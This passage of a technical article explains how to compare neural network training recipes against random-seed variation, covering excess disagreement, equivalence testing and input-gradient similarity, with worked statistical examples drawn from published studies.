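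Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that the initial weights had the larger effect, though data order mattered more at higher learning rates. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, found the reverse in a small network that tells vehicles from animals. Pairs disagreed on 3.4% to 6.0% of the 8,000 test images when only the initial weights varied, and on 2.7% to 14.7% when only the data order varied. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (first titled *Calibrated Chaos*), repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a minimal change to the initial weights. The change could produce as much disagreement as a new seed, but this depended on how long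 the network trained. Because these results are mixed, no single source can stand in for the others, and it is safest to vary them all together.

Networks trained with the same recipe should differ only in their random seed. The number of training steps and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to use should stay the same. The comparison should include every seed that was run, not just the best ones. Both recipes should also run on the same type of hardware. Fort and colleagues found that identical runs on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, always learned the same function, while identical runs on a GPU did not. If one recipe ran on a TPU and the other on a GPU, the hardware would be part of the difference between them.

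The test inputs must be the same for seed pairs and cross pairs. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) repeated its measurements on three train/test splits of each dataset. For one method on one dataset, the disagreement rate varied by 5.6 percentage points across splits. A seed baseline taken from another paper or test set can therefore be wrong by more than the effect being studied.

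When networks produce their answers by random sampling, as language models often do, a comparison across seeds also needs a baseline for how much one network's results vary between evaluations. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted training problems by difficulty according to a language model's sampled answers, then compared the resulting sets of problems across seeds. With 32 samples per problem, the sets from different seeds had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical sets. The sets from two evaluations of one unchanged model had an overlap of only 0.798, so sampling noise alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. With 128 samples the share was still about 74%, though that figure comes from a single seed pair. Someone comparing sampled outputs should evaluate each network twice and report how much the two results differ.

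### Counting networks instead of pairs

Ten networks from each of two recipes give 45 seed pairs per recipe and 100 cross pairs. The resulting 190 disagreement rates come from only 20 training runs, and one unusual network affects nine seed pairs and ten cross pairs.

Treating the pairs as independent makes the results look much too precise. Suppose some networks are more erratic than others, and each pair's disagreement is the sum of a contribution from each of its two networks. The true standard error of the mean over 45 seed pairs is then three times the value from the usual formula for independent observations.

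Bootstrapping whole networks avoids this, as in Tieman and Markou's comparison of language models. Each round draws ten networks per recipe and recomputes the mean disagreements from the stored rates, so nothing has to be retrained. When a round draws the same network twice, the calculation must leave out the pair formed by the two copies, because it has zero disagreement and no real seed pair would. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on which seeds the experimenter ran. The conclusion applies only to the test inputs used, but resampling the inputs in the same rounds extends it to other inputs from the same source.

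The comparison requires at least two networks per recipe, but two give only one seed pair, which can't show how much results vary between pairs. The smaller the difference between recipes that would matter, the more networks it takes to detect it.

### Subtracting the seed baseline

For label disagreement, there is an exact way to separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed. Write network $f$'s answer to input $x$ as a one-hot vector $u_f(x)$, a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. The product $u_f(x) \cdot u_g(x)$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ, so the disagreement rate is

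$$d(f,g) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[u_f(x) \cdot u_g(x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs.

Now average the one-hot vectors over all the networks that recipe $A$ could produce. The result, $v_A(x)$, is a list of vote shares. If 70% of the networks call a photograph a cat and 30% call it a dog, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. Different training runs are independent, so the average product of two networks' answers equals the product of their averages. The mean disagreement over cross pairs, and over seed pairs from each recipe, is therefore

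$$\bar d_{AB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[v_A \cdot v_B\right], \qquad \bar d_{AA} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\lVert v_A \rVert^2, \qquad \bar d_{BB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\lVert v_B \rVert^2.$$

Doubling the cross-pair mean and subtracting both seed-pair means cancels the ones and leaves a perfect square:

$$2\bar d_{AB} - \bar d_{AA} - \bar d_{BB} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert v_A \rVert^2 + \lVert v_B \rVert^2 - 2\,v_A \cdot v_B\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert v_A - v_B \rVert^2.$$

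The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two recipes' average predictions. Half of it is easier to read, because it is in the same units as a disagreement rate:

$$\Delta = \bar d_{AB} - \frac{\bar d_{AA} + \bar d_{BB}}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert v_A - v_B \rVert^2.$$

This *excess disagreement* is the disagreement that changing the recipe adds beyond what changing the seed causes. An excess of one percentage point could mean that the recipes always give different labels on 1% of inputs and have the same vote shares on the rest. It could also mean that, on every input, one recipe's networks split 60 to 40 between two classes while the other's split 50 to 50. Because the distance is squared, small shifts in vote share add little to the excess, even when spread over many inputs.

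A square cannot be negative, so the cross-pair mean is never below the average of the two seed-pair means, but it can be below one of them. Suppose that 60% of recipe $A$'s networks classify a photograph as a cat and 40% classify it as a dog, while all of recipe $B$'s networks classify it as a cat. Two networks from $A$ then disagree 48% of the time, but a network from $A$ and one from $B$ disagree only 40% of the time, even though the recipes differ. Two networks from $B$ never disagree, so the excess is $40 - (48 + 0)/2 = 16$ points.

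Training recipes often differ in how much their networks vary between seeds. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* tested co-distillation, which trains two networks side by side and penalises differences between their outputs. It reduced the disagreement between separate runs on CIFAR-10 from 5.7% to 4.3%. An ordinary network and a co-distilled one could therefore disagree on as little as about 5.0%, less than two ordinary networks do. Anyone who had measured only the ordinary recipe's seed baseline might conclude that co-distillation changes nothing, so both recipes need a baseline.

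An estimate of the excess from a finite number of networks can fall slightly below zero by chance. It can also be much too high if the seed-pair means include each network's comparison with itself, where disagreement is zero. With ten networks per recipe, including these comparisons would reduce a true seed-pair disagreement of 10% to 9% and raise the excess by one percentage point.

An excess of zero means that the two recipes have the same vote shares on practically every input. Individual networks can still disagree often. If both recipes produced networks that guess at random among ten classes, pairs from the same recipe and pairs from different recipes would both disagree about 90% of the time, and the excess would be zero. The probabilities behind the labels may also differ.

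The excess also doesn't measure how a network's answers to different inputs are related. Suppose half of recipe $A$'s networks answer "cat" to both of two photographs, and the other half answer "dog" to both. Half of recipe $B$'s networks answer "cat" to the first and "dog" to the second, and the other half do the reverse. Both recipes split evenly on each photograph, so all three means are 50% and the excess is zero. Yet no network from $A$ computes the same function as any network from $B$. The difference appears in the individual pair scores, because every cross pair disagrees on exactly one photograph, while a seed pair disagrees on neither or both. One should therefore compare the spread of the pair scores as well as their means.

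Jordan's results suggest that this problem is small for ordinary, fully trained image classifiers. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, each time for 64 passes through the data, and tested whether an error on one test image made an error on another more likely. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, so if errors were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs. Both were correct in 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. If errors are this close to independent, the vote shares on single images describe a recipe's errors almost completely. They describe errors less completely for networks trained for only 4 or 16 passes, because those networks' errors on different images rose and fell together from run to run.

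### Showing that two recipes are equivalent

If the excess is close to zero, one could check whether it differs significantly from zero by shuffling the recipe labels. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 networks into two groups of ten. If the recipes are the same, the real division should give an excess similar to those from the other divisions. A real excess larger than 95% of those is evidence of a difference.

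Failing to find evidence of a difference shows very little, because a small experiment will miss large differences. With three networks per recipe, there are only ten ways to divide the six networks into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, and the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold however different the recipes are. If failing to find a difference counted as proof of sameness, training fewer networks would make sameness easier to prove.

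To show that two networks are the same, the experimenter has to assume they differ until the data show otherwise. The experimenter chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that will still count as the same, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard procedure is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), which drug regulators use to decide whether the body absorbs a generic medicine in the same way as the original.

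The margin can be set relative to how often seed pairs disagree. If they disagree on about 10% of inputs, one percentage point is a reasonable margin, because someone who already accepts that much disagreement from retraining would care little if a recipe change added less than a tenth more. The experimenter must set the margin before looking at any cross pair.

Suppose that ten networks per recipe then give the following results:

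- Seed pairs disagree on 10.0% of inputs for recipe $A$ and 9.6% for recipe $B$.
- Cross pairs disagree on 10.1%, so the estimated excess is $10.1 - 9.8 = 0.3$ points.
- Resampling the networks gives a standard error of 0.25 points.

One test tries to reject an excess of $+1$ or more, and the other tries to reject an excess of $-1$ or less:

$$t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{1.0 - 0.3}{0.25} = 2.8, \qquad t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{0.3 + 1.0}{0.25} = 5.2.$$

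With 20 networks in two groups, each t value has to exceed about 1.73 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Both do, so the recipes are equivalent within one point. The 90% confidence interval, from −0.13 to 0.73, leads to the same conclusion because it lies entirely inside the margin. The t distribution is only an approximation when there are few networks, so a confidence interval from resampling is a useful check.

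The next table keeps the estimate at 0.3 points and changes only the number of networks, assuming the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

| Networks per recipe | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference from zero? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | −0.67 to 1.27 | No | Not shown |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.13 to 0.73 | No | Yes |
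| 100 | 0.08 | 0.17 to 0.43 | Yes | Yes |

The experiments with three and ten networks both show no significant difference between the recipes, but only the one with ten supports the claim that they are equivalent for the stated purpose. With 100 networks, the recipes are measurably different but still equivalent for that purpose.

The true excess cannot be negative, so only the upper test matters. Scores that can be positive or negative, such as a difference in accuracy, need both tests.

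A margin based on the seed baseline is looser for noisier recipes. A tenth of the seed disagreement is 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 but 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, so it makes sense to add an upper limit based on how much harm errors would do. The average can also hide a serious difference in a small group of inputs. An excess of half a point would pass the test above, but the recipes could be giving different answers every time on one input in 200. If those inputs are the ones that matter, they need a separate test.

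An equivalence margin is the largest difference that is too small to matter, which is not the same as the smallest difference an experiment can detect. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict brain activity and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses. From 15 seeds, they concluded that they could not reliably separate methods whose correlations differed by less than 0.00077. They sensibly used this figure to avoid claiming improvements that might be luck. But a measured difference below 0.00077 does not show that two methods are equivalent. That would take a reason to think a difference of that size doesn't matter, and a confidence interval that excludes larger differences.

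### How much seeds differ in practice

Fort and colleagues studied why averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in random seed. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. The weights from different runs were almost at right angles to each other, while the weights saved at different points in one run remained similar. Predictions also differed more between runs than within a run, even on unfamiliar inputs. When the 71% network received images of house numbers instead of the objects it had learned, its predictions diverged about two and a half times as much between runs as within a run.

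They also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their answers were related only through their accuracy. For accuracies $a$ and $b$ and $C$ classes, with wrong answers spread evenly, the rate is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

This formula predicts that two networks with 94% accuracy, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 recipe in the opening table, would disagree on 11.6% of images. They actually disagree on 5.7%, about half as many. On ImageNet, the formula predicts 42%, and the actual figure is 15%. Networks trained from different seeds are therefore far from identical, but much more alike than the formula predicts from their accuracies.

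In that table, the disagreement between seeds is almost equal to the error rate for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jordan describes a property, discovered by Jiang and colleagues in 2021, that would explain this. A recipe is *class-wise calibrated* if, among the images that 30% of its networks call cats, 30% are cats, and likewise for every other class and percentage. On any image, a randomly chosen network is right with a probability equal to the share of networks that choose the correct class. Under calibration, a class chosen by a share $v_c$ of the networks is correct with probability $v_c$, so the average accuracy is $\mathbb{E}_x \sum_c v_c^2$. Two seeds agree at this same rate, $1 - \bar d_{AA}$, so the error rate must equal the disagreement rate.

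The error rate gives a rough estimate of how often networks with different seeds will disagree, which is useful before training more of them, but it shouldn't replace a measured baseline. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, disagreement is only about two-thirds of the error rate, because networks with different seeds make the same mistakes more often than they would under a calibrated training recipe.

Jordan also showed that networks trained with different seeds differ much more in which images they get wrong than in overall accuracy. After full training, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Most of this variation was due to chance because the test set is finite. When Jordan split the test set in two, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average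 on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation on unlimited new images would be 0.033 points.

That stability did not extend to unfamiliar data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figure was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. A baseline measured on familiar inputs can therefore be much too narrow for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. When two versions of BERT were each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

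Banerjee and colleagues looked for differences between networks that don't show up in their predicted labels. For a classifier with two classes, they computed the *logit gap*, the score of one class minus the score of the other, on every test image. They then compared the distribution of a single network's gaps with the average distribution over many seeds. The classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two distributions by the largest vertical distance between their cumulative curves, but with thousands of images it rejects the hypothesis that they match even when the differences are trivial. Their version can give some images less weight, and it reports $\hat\alpha$, the smallest share of images that must be discounted for the test to stop rejecting. Two of their networks had accuracies of 91.52% and 91.57%, but $\hat\alpha$ was 0.005 for one and 0.134 for the other. The network with the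 higher value also disagreed more with the rest.

They recommend trying at least 30 seeds, because all of their averages of 30 networks had an $\hat\alpha$ of 0.05 or less, compared with 77% of their averages of three. This number is a guide to representing one recipe well, and comparing two recipes may take fewer or more seeds. Passing the test is also limited evidence that two networks compute the same function. The test starts by assuming that the network is typical, so passing only means that the data did not contradict this assumption. It also compares the distributions of gaps without matching them image by image. If two networks produced the same set of gaps but assigned them to different images, their distributions would be identical even though their functions differed.

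High accuracy can make agreement between networks look more impressive than it is. For example, in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from different seeds to decide whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, had rank 0 or 1. The rank measures how plentiful the curve's rational solutions are. Each network read 128 numbers computed from the curve. On average, two networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. Konda concludes that all 50 effectively compute the same function.

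But the networks were right on 98.7% of the rank 0 curves and 99.5% of the rank 1 curves, an error rate of about 0.9%. Two such networks can disagree on at most 1.8% of curves, and would disagree on about that share if their errors were independent. The observed 0.8% disagreement is a little under half of that level, about the same proportion as for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which would not be considered a single function. Also, 60% of the test curves had exact duplicates in the training data, which makes agreement easier. Konda's stronger evidence is that all pairs of networks were about equally far apart, with no clusters. This suggests that the recipe leads to one type of solution with small variations. The 0.8% disagreement is a useful baseline for comparing other recipes on the same curves.

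Konda also tried moving in a straight line from one network's weights to another's. At the worst point along that line, accuracy fell to 44% on average, which is below chance. Konda did not match up the neurons first, so weight symmetries alone could cause this drop, even between networks with identical outputs.

Ying and colleagues' brain-encoding networks made nearly the same predictions despite very different weight changes. Each network consisted of a large pretrained model that processes video, sound and text, a small trainable add-on called an adapter, and a final layer that predicted activity in 1,000 brain regions as people watched films. The researchers compared all 105 pairs of adapters from 15 random seeds. The cosine similarity between two adapters' weight changes was 0.026, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Their changes to the final predictions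 had a correlation of 0.934.

The low similarity of the weights was almost inevitable, because an adapter of this kind changes the weights by the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts out random and barely changes during training. Any two seeds therefore give nearly unrelated weight changes, whatever the adapters compute. The similarity of their effects on the activations rose as the data passed through the network, from 0.355 after one layer to 0.595 after 16 and 0.860 at layer 32, where the final layer takes its input. The part of each prediction that was specific to the seed was about a tenth of the prediction's size and did not correlate with the brain activity.

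All 15 networks shared the same pretrained model, however, so this baseline covers only the random choices in fine-tuning. Pretraining the large model again with a new seed might change the predictions much more. Ying and colleagues used the baseline to compare changes in the recipe with a change of seed. When they changed the adapter's size, the layer it fed into or the selection of training data, the networks' errors were almost as similar as when they changed only the seed. The errors were substantially less similar when they replaced the pretrained model or the type of final layer.

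## Comparing input gradients

Two image classifiers can give a photograph the same score and still react differently when one corner of it becomes slightly brighter. The input gradient measures that reaction. For a score $f(x)$ that depends on $d$ input coordinates, it is the vector

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

and each entry is the rate at which the score changes with one coordinate. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a gradient comparison uses 3,072 pairs of numbers per image, while a comparison of one score uses a single pair.

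### What gradients add to outputs

Suppose $f$ and $g$ have equal gradients throughout a connected region, meaning that a path inside the region joins any two of its points. If they also have equal values at one point $x_0$ in the region, then they are equal everywhere in it, because the difference $h = f - g$ is zero at $x_0$ and has zero gradient, so it stays zero along any path from $x_0$ in the region. If the gradients instead differ by at most $\eta$, then $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\eta L$ at the end of such a path of length $L$.

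The converse needs exact equality. Functions that are equal throughout an open region have equal gradients there, but functions that are only close can have very different ones. Take

$$g(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sin\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, but the slopes differ by as much as $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01 and the slopes by as much as 100.

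This example depends on very tight ripples, and a limit on curvature rules them out. Suppose that $|h|$ never exceeds $\delta$ and that the slope of $h$ changes at a rate of at most $M$. Over a step of length $r$, a slope of $h'$ would change $h$ by at least $r|h'| - Mr^2/2$, but $h$ cannot change by more than $2\delta$. Choosing the step that gives the tightest limit, $r = 2\sqrt{\delta/M}$, leads to

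$$|h'| \leq 2\sqrt{\delta M}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the slopes differ by at most 0.2. They can differ by more in the sine example because its $M$ is a million.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, prove a related result for language models. If two models are smooth enough and give nearly the same probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), certain statistics of their gradients must also be similar. Comparing gradients therefore adds little for smooth networks whose outputs are known to be very close everywhere, but it adds much more when the outputs are only roughly similar or when a test has compared only labels.

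### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

A classifier's labels put almost no constraint on its input gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this for classifiers with two classes in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. For any such classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

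Their construction works by sliding $g$ up or down. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" when its score is positive.

1. Divide the inputs into regions that each have a single label.
2. In every "yes" region, add a constant to $g$ that makes it positive throughout. In every "no" region, subtract a constant that makes it negative throughout. Constants do not affect gradients.
3. Within a distance $\varepsilon/2$ of the boundary, multiply the result by $2d(x)/\varepsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The score then falls smoothly to zero at the boundary, so the pieces join up.

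For example, let the original score be $x$ itself, so that positive numbers get "yes" and the slope is 1 everywhere. Let $g(x) = \sin(10x)$. Outside the thin strip around zero, the new score is $\sin(10x) + 1.1$ for positive $x$ and $\sin(10x) - 1.1$ for negative $x$. The labels are unchanged, but the slope now varies between −10 and 10.

The scores change as well. At $x = 3$ the original gives 3 and the new function about 0.11. The theorem therefore applies to networks that agree on labels, but not to those that also agree on probabilities. It also shows only that such a classifier exists, and training might never produce one.

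Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, with different initial weights, to find out what training does produce. They compared gradients for the same input across networks using Pearson correlation, which is the cosine between two vectors after subtracting each one's mean. For reference, they also compared gradients for different inputs within one network.

| Dataset | Inputs on which any two networks disagreed | Same input, different seeds | Different inputs, same network |
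|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 57.0% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 6.0% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 9.8% | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Taiwanese Credit (loan default) | 8.2% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 6.1% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 3.7% | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Agreement on labels did not reliably predict agreement on gradients. The Seizure networks disagreed on fewer inputs than the Adult networks and classified about 97% of inputs correctly. Yet Seizure networks trained from different seeds had gradients for the same recording that were hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two unrelated recordings. With the seed fixed, removing a single training example lowered the correlation between Seizure networks to 0.59. The Colon figure may be high partly because all the Colon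 networks started from the same pretrained model.

Two networks can also have different input gradients when both give only correct answers. This happens with some networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock).

### Choosing which output to differentiate

It is tempting to differentiate the logit of the correct class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why this is unsafe. Softmax ignores an amount added equally to all logits even when that amount depends on the input. If $\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + q(x)$ for every class $c$, the probabilities are unchanged, but

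$$\nabla \tilde z_c(x) = \nabla z_c(x) + \nabla q(x),$$

and $q$ can be anything. Two networks with identical probabilities on every possible input can therefore have unrelated logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the important parts of an image. A shift common to all logits radically changed the highlighted area and left the network's probabilities as they were.

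Two outputs avoid this. One is the difference between two logits, $z_a - z_b$, from which the shift cancels. The other is the log-probability of a class, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j).$$

This is a weighted sum of logit differences, so the shift cancels here too.

The weights $p_j$ cause problems when a network is very confident. If $p_c$ is 0.999, the gradient is a sum of logit-difference gradients whose weights add up to only 0.001. Cosine similarity ignores the small size, but the direction depends on how the remaining 0.001 of probability is divided among the other classes. One network may assign most of it to "dog" and the other to "fox", and their gradients will then point in different directions even though both networks are nearly certain of "cat". In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by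 about 17, and the computed gradient may be zero or mostly rounding error. A logit difference avoids these problems, so it is the better choice for confident networks.

The gradients must be compared for the same class or pair of classes in both networks. Suppose two networks with two classes have identical gradients but predict different classes for some input. If each gradient were instead taken from the score of that network's predicted class, the two would be exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1. With ten classes, there are nine independent logit differences, and a claim about all the probabilities needs all nine, not just one.

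*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based attribution methods fluctuated significantly depending on whether they explained logits or probabilities. A published gradient similarity is hard to interpret unless the experimenters state which output they differentiated.

### From gradients to a similarity score

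For a cross pair $f$ and $g$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Express the test inputs in coordinates that both networks share. If each network rescales the pixels in its own way, differentiate with respect to the original pixels.
2. Fix the output and the class, and compute both gradients for every test input.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two gradients for each input, then average over inputs:

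$$s(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right].$$

4. Do the same for seed pairs from each recipe.

For instance, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. As with distances between probabilities, the average cosine can hide large differences on a few inputs, so the spread is worth reporting too.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients. If $g = 2f$, the cosine is 1 everywhere, although any change in the input changes $g$ twice as much as $f$. The cosine is also 1 if $g$ is any other strictly increasing function of $f$. A cosine of 1 therefore shows that the two scores rise fastest in the same direction, but the scores themselves may differ. Reporting the ratio of the gradients' lengths and comparing the outputs would reveal these differences.

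### Why beating chance is weak evidence

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed one is just one coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.018.$$

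If the errors were independent between images, the average cosine over 1,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.0006. An average of 0.01 would then be about 17 standard deviations above chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees.

Passing this test shows only that the gradients have something in common, as we would expect of any two networks trained on the same task. For example, if both learned that blue pixels favour "ship", their gradients will share a component on every photograph, whatever else they learned.

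The figure of 0.018 is also too small for real gradients. It holds only if all 3,072 coordinates vary independently, but neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If gradients were constant over blocks of four by four pixels, only 192 coordinates would vary independently, and the standard deviation would rise to 0.072. The seed baseline and the same comparison on mismatched inputs are both much more informative standards.

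### Wider networks have more similar gradients

Wang, Siskind and Wang's *Great Minds Think Alike* (2024) is the largest study of gradient similarity between separately trained image classifiers. They trained shallow and deep versions of plain convolutional networks and of ResNets, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. They varied the width (the number of channels per layer) over five values from 10 to 160 and trained 100 networks with different seeds at each width. They used three datasets of small images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, the last of which has 200 classes. For each pair of networks, they averaged the cosine between the input gradients over 1,000 test images.

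Similarity rose with the width of either network, so a wide network and a narrow one were more alike than two narrow ones that differed only in seed. This is because narrow networks vary more between seeds, which is also why a wide network and a narrow one can disagree less often than two narrow ones.

The pattern has a simple geometric explanation. For a given image, scale every network's gradient to length 1 and average the gradients over all the networks a recipe could produce. The average has a length $m$ between 0 and 1, which is shorter the more the networks vary, and a mean direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the mean directions of recipes $A$ and $B$, the expected cosines are

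$$\rho_{AA} = m_A^2, \qquad \rho_{BB} = m_B^2, \qquad \rho_{AB} = m_A m_B \cos\theta.$$

Suppose wide networks have $m = 0.6$, narrow ones have $m = 0.3$, and both have the same mean direction. Wide seed pairs then have a cosine of 0.36, narrow seed pairs 0.09, and cross pairs 0.18.

Wang and colleagues estimated the mean directions by averaging the gradients of 100 networks. Within each architecture, the mean directions were nearly the same at every width and depth, with cosines close to 1. The mean directions of plain networks were less similar to those of ResNets.

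These cosines describe recipes, and single networks can be very different from one another. In an experiment on the role of the initial weights, two networks with different initial weights and data orders had an average cosine of only 0.075. That is far above chance but still an angle of about 86 degrees. Averaging removes most of this variation. If single networks have a cosine of $\rho$ and share a mean direction, the averages of two separate groups of $M$ networks have a cosine of about

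$$\frac{M\rho}{1 + (M-1)\rho},$$

which is 0.89 for $\rho = 0.075$ and $M = 100$. A near-perfect match between averages is thus compatible with almost perpendicular gradients in any two of the networks.

By the formulas above, the ratio $\rho_{AB}/\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}$ equals $\cos\theta$, so it shows whether two recipes share a mean direction after removing seed variation. In the example it is $0.18/\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.09} = 1$. Subtracting from the seed baseline, as with disagreement rates, gives $(0.36 + 0.09)/2 - 0.18 = 0.045$, which is above zero because the narrow networks vary more between seeds. The ratio is better for judging whether two recipes learn the same typical sensitivity, but it becomes very unstable if the seed-pair cosines are close to zero. The difference is better for judging whether the recipes are interchangeable.

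Several checks support the main finding. Untrained networks had cosines close to 0, so the similarity comes from training. The trend held when the experimenters changed the batch size, learning rate or optimiser, and when they differentiated either logits or probabilities. Small vision transformers also showed it, although they varied more between seeds. The shared direction also had practical effects. When Wang and colleagues altered images using one network's gradient and tested them on another network, gradients from wide networks did more damage to narrow networks than gradients from narrow networks did to wide ones. The average gradient of many networks did more damage than any single network's gradient.

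The trend had exceptions. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, similarity had an extra peak among very narrow networks, with a width of about 10. Networks of similar depth were the most alike, so making one network deeper did not always increase the similarity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are small. It is still unknown whether the trend continues for large classifiers trained on full-sized photographs.

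The closest later study is *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026). They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. In some pools they varied only the initial weights, the data order or dropout, and in another they varied all three. They then measured how many of the highest-ranked input features two networks' gradients had in common, using only inputs that both networks put in the same class. On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap. On the two image collections, the source of randomness mattered less. Having many networks with nearly the best accuracy did not mean that their gradients agreed less. The study did not vary width, so it does not test the trend. Its scores are also on a different scale, since two random rankings would share a quarter of their top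 25% of features.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the internal activations of networks appear to become more alike as the networks grow, but that this depends crucially on the measure of similarity. Comparisons of gradients could also depend on the measure, and the cosine is only one option.

### Comparing sensitivity over a whole dataset

The cosine compares gradients for one output and one input at a time. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) proposes the Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS), which summarises how a network responds to small changes over a whole dataset. It can compare final outputs or the activations of any layer.

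Let $f$ now return a list of numbers. Its Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is a table with the gradient of each number as a row. If the input moves a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $v$, the squared distance that the outputs move is approximately

$$\epsilon^2\, v^\top J_f(x)^\top J_f(x)\, v.$$

The score uses $k$ chosen directions of input change, which form the columns of a matrix $P$. Averaging over the dataset gives a $k \times k$ matrix that records how strongly $f$ responds to each direction and combination of directions:

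$$G_f = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(J_f(x)P)^\top (J_f(x)P)\right].$$

After adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $G_f$ and $G_g$ to make them invertible, which turns them into $\tilde G_f$ and $\tilde G_g$, the score is

$$\text{S-RAS}(f,g) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left\lVert \log\left(\tilde G_f^{-1/2}\,\tilde G_g\,\tilde G_f^{-1/2}\right)\right\rVert_F\right).$$

The matrix inside the logarithm expresses $g$'s sensitivity relative to $f$'s. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two matrices are identical.

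The following two examples use $k = 2$ and ignore the small added term. If $f$ has average squared sensitivities of 4 and 1 to the two directions and $g$ has 1 and 4, the relative sensitivities are 1/4 and 4, and the score is 0.25. If $g = 2f$, both relative sensitivities are 4, and the score is again 0.25. A variant that first divides each matrix by its total sensitivity gives 0.25 for the first example and 1 for the second.

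For random small changes built from the chosen directions, the average squared responses of $f$ and $g$, including the small added term, differ by a factor of at most $S^{-\sqrt{k}}$, where $S$ is the score and $k$ is the number of directions. At a score of 0.9, the bound is much looser with more directions, rising from about 1.5 for 16 directions to about 18 for 768.

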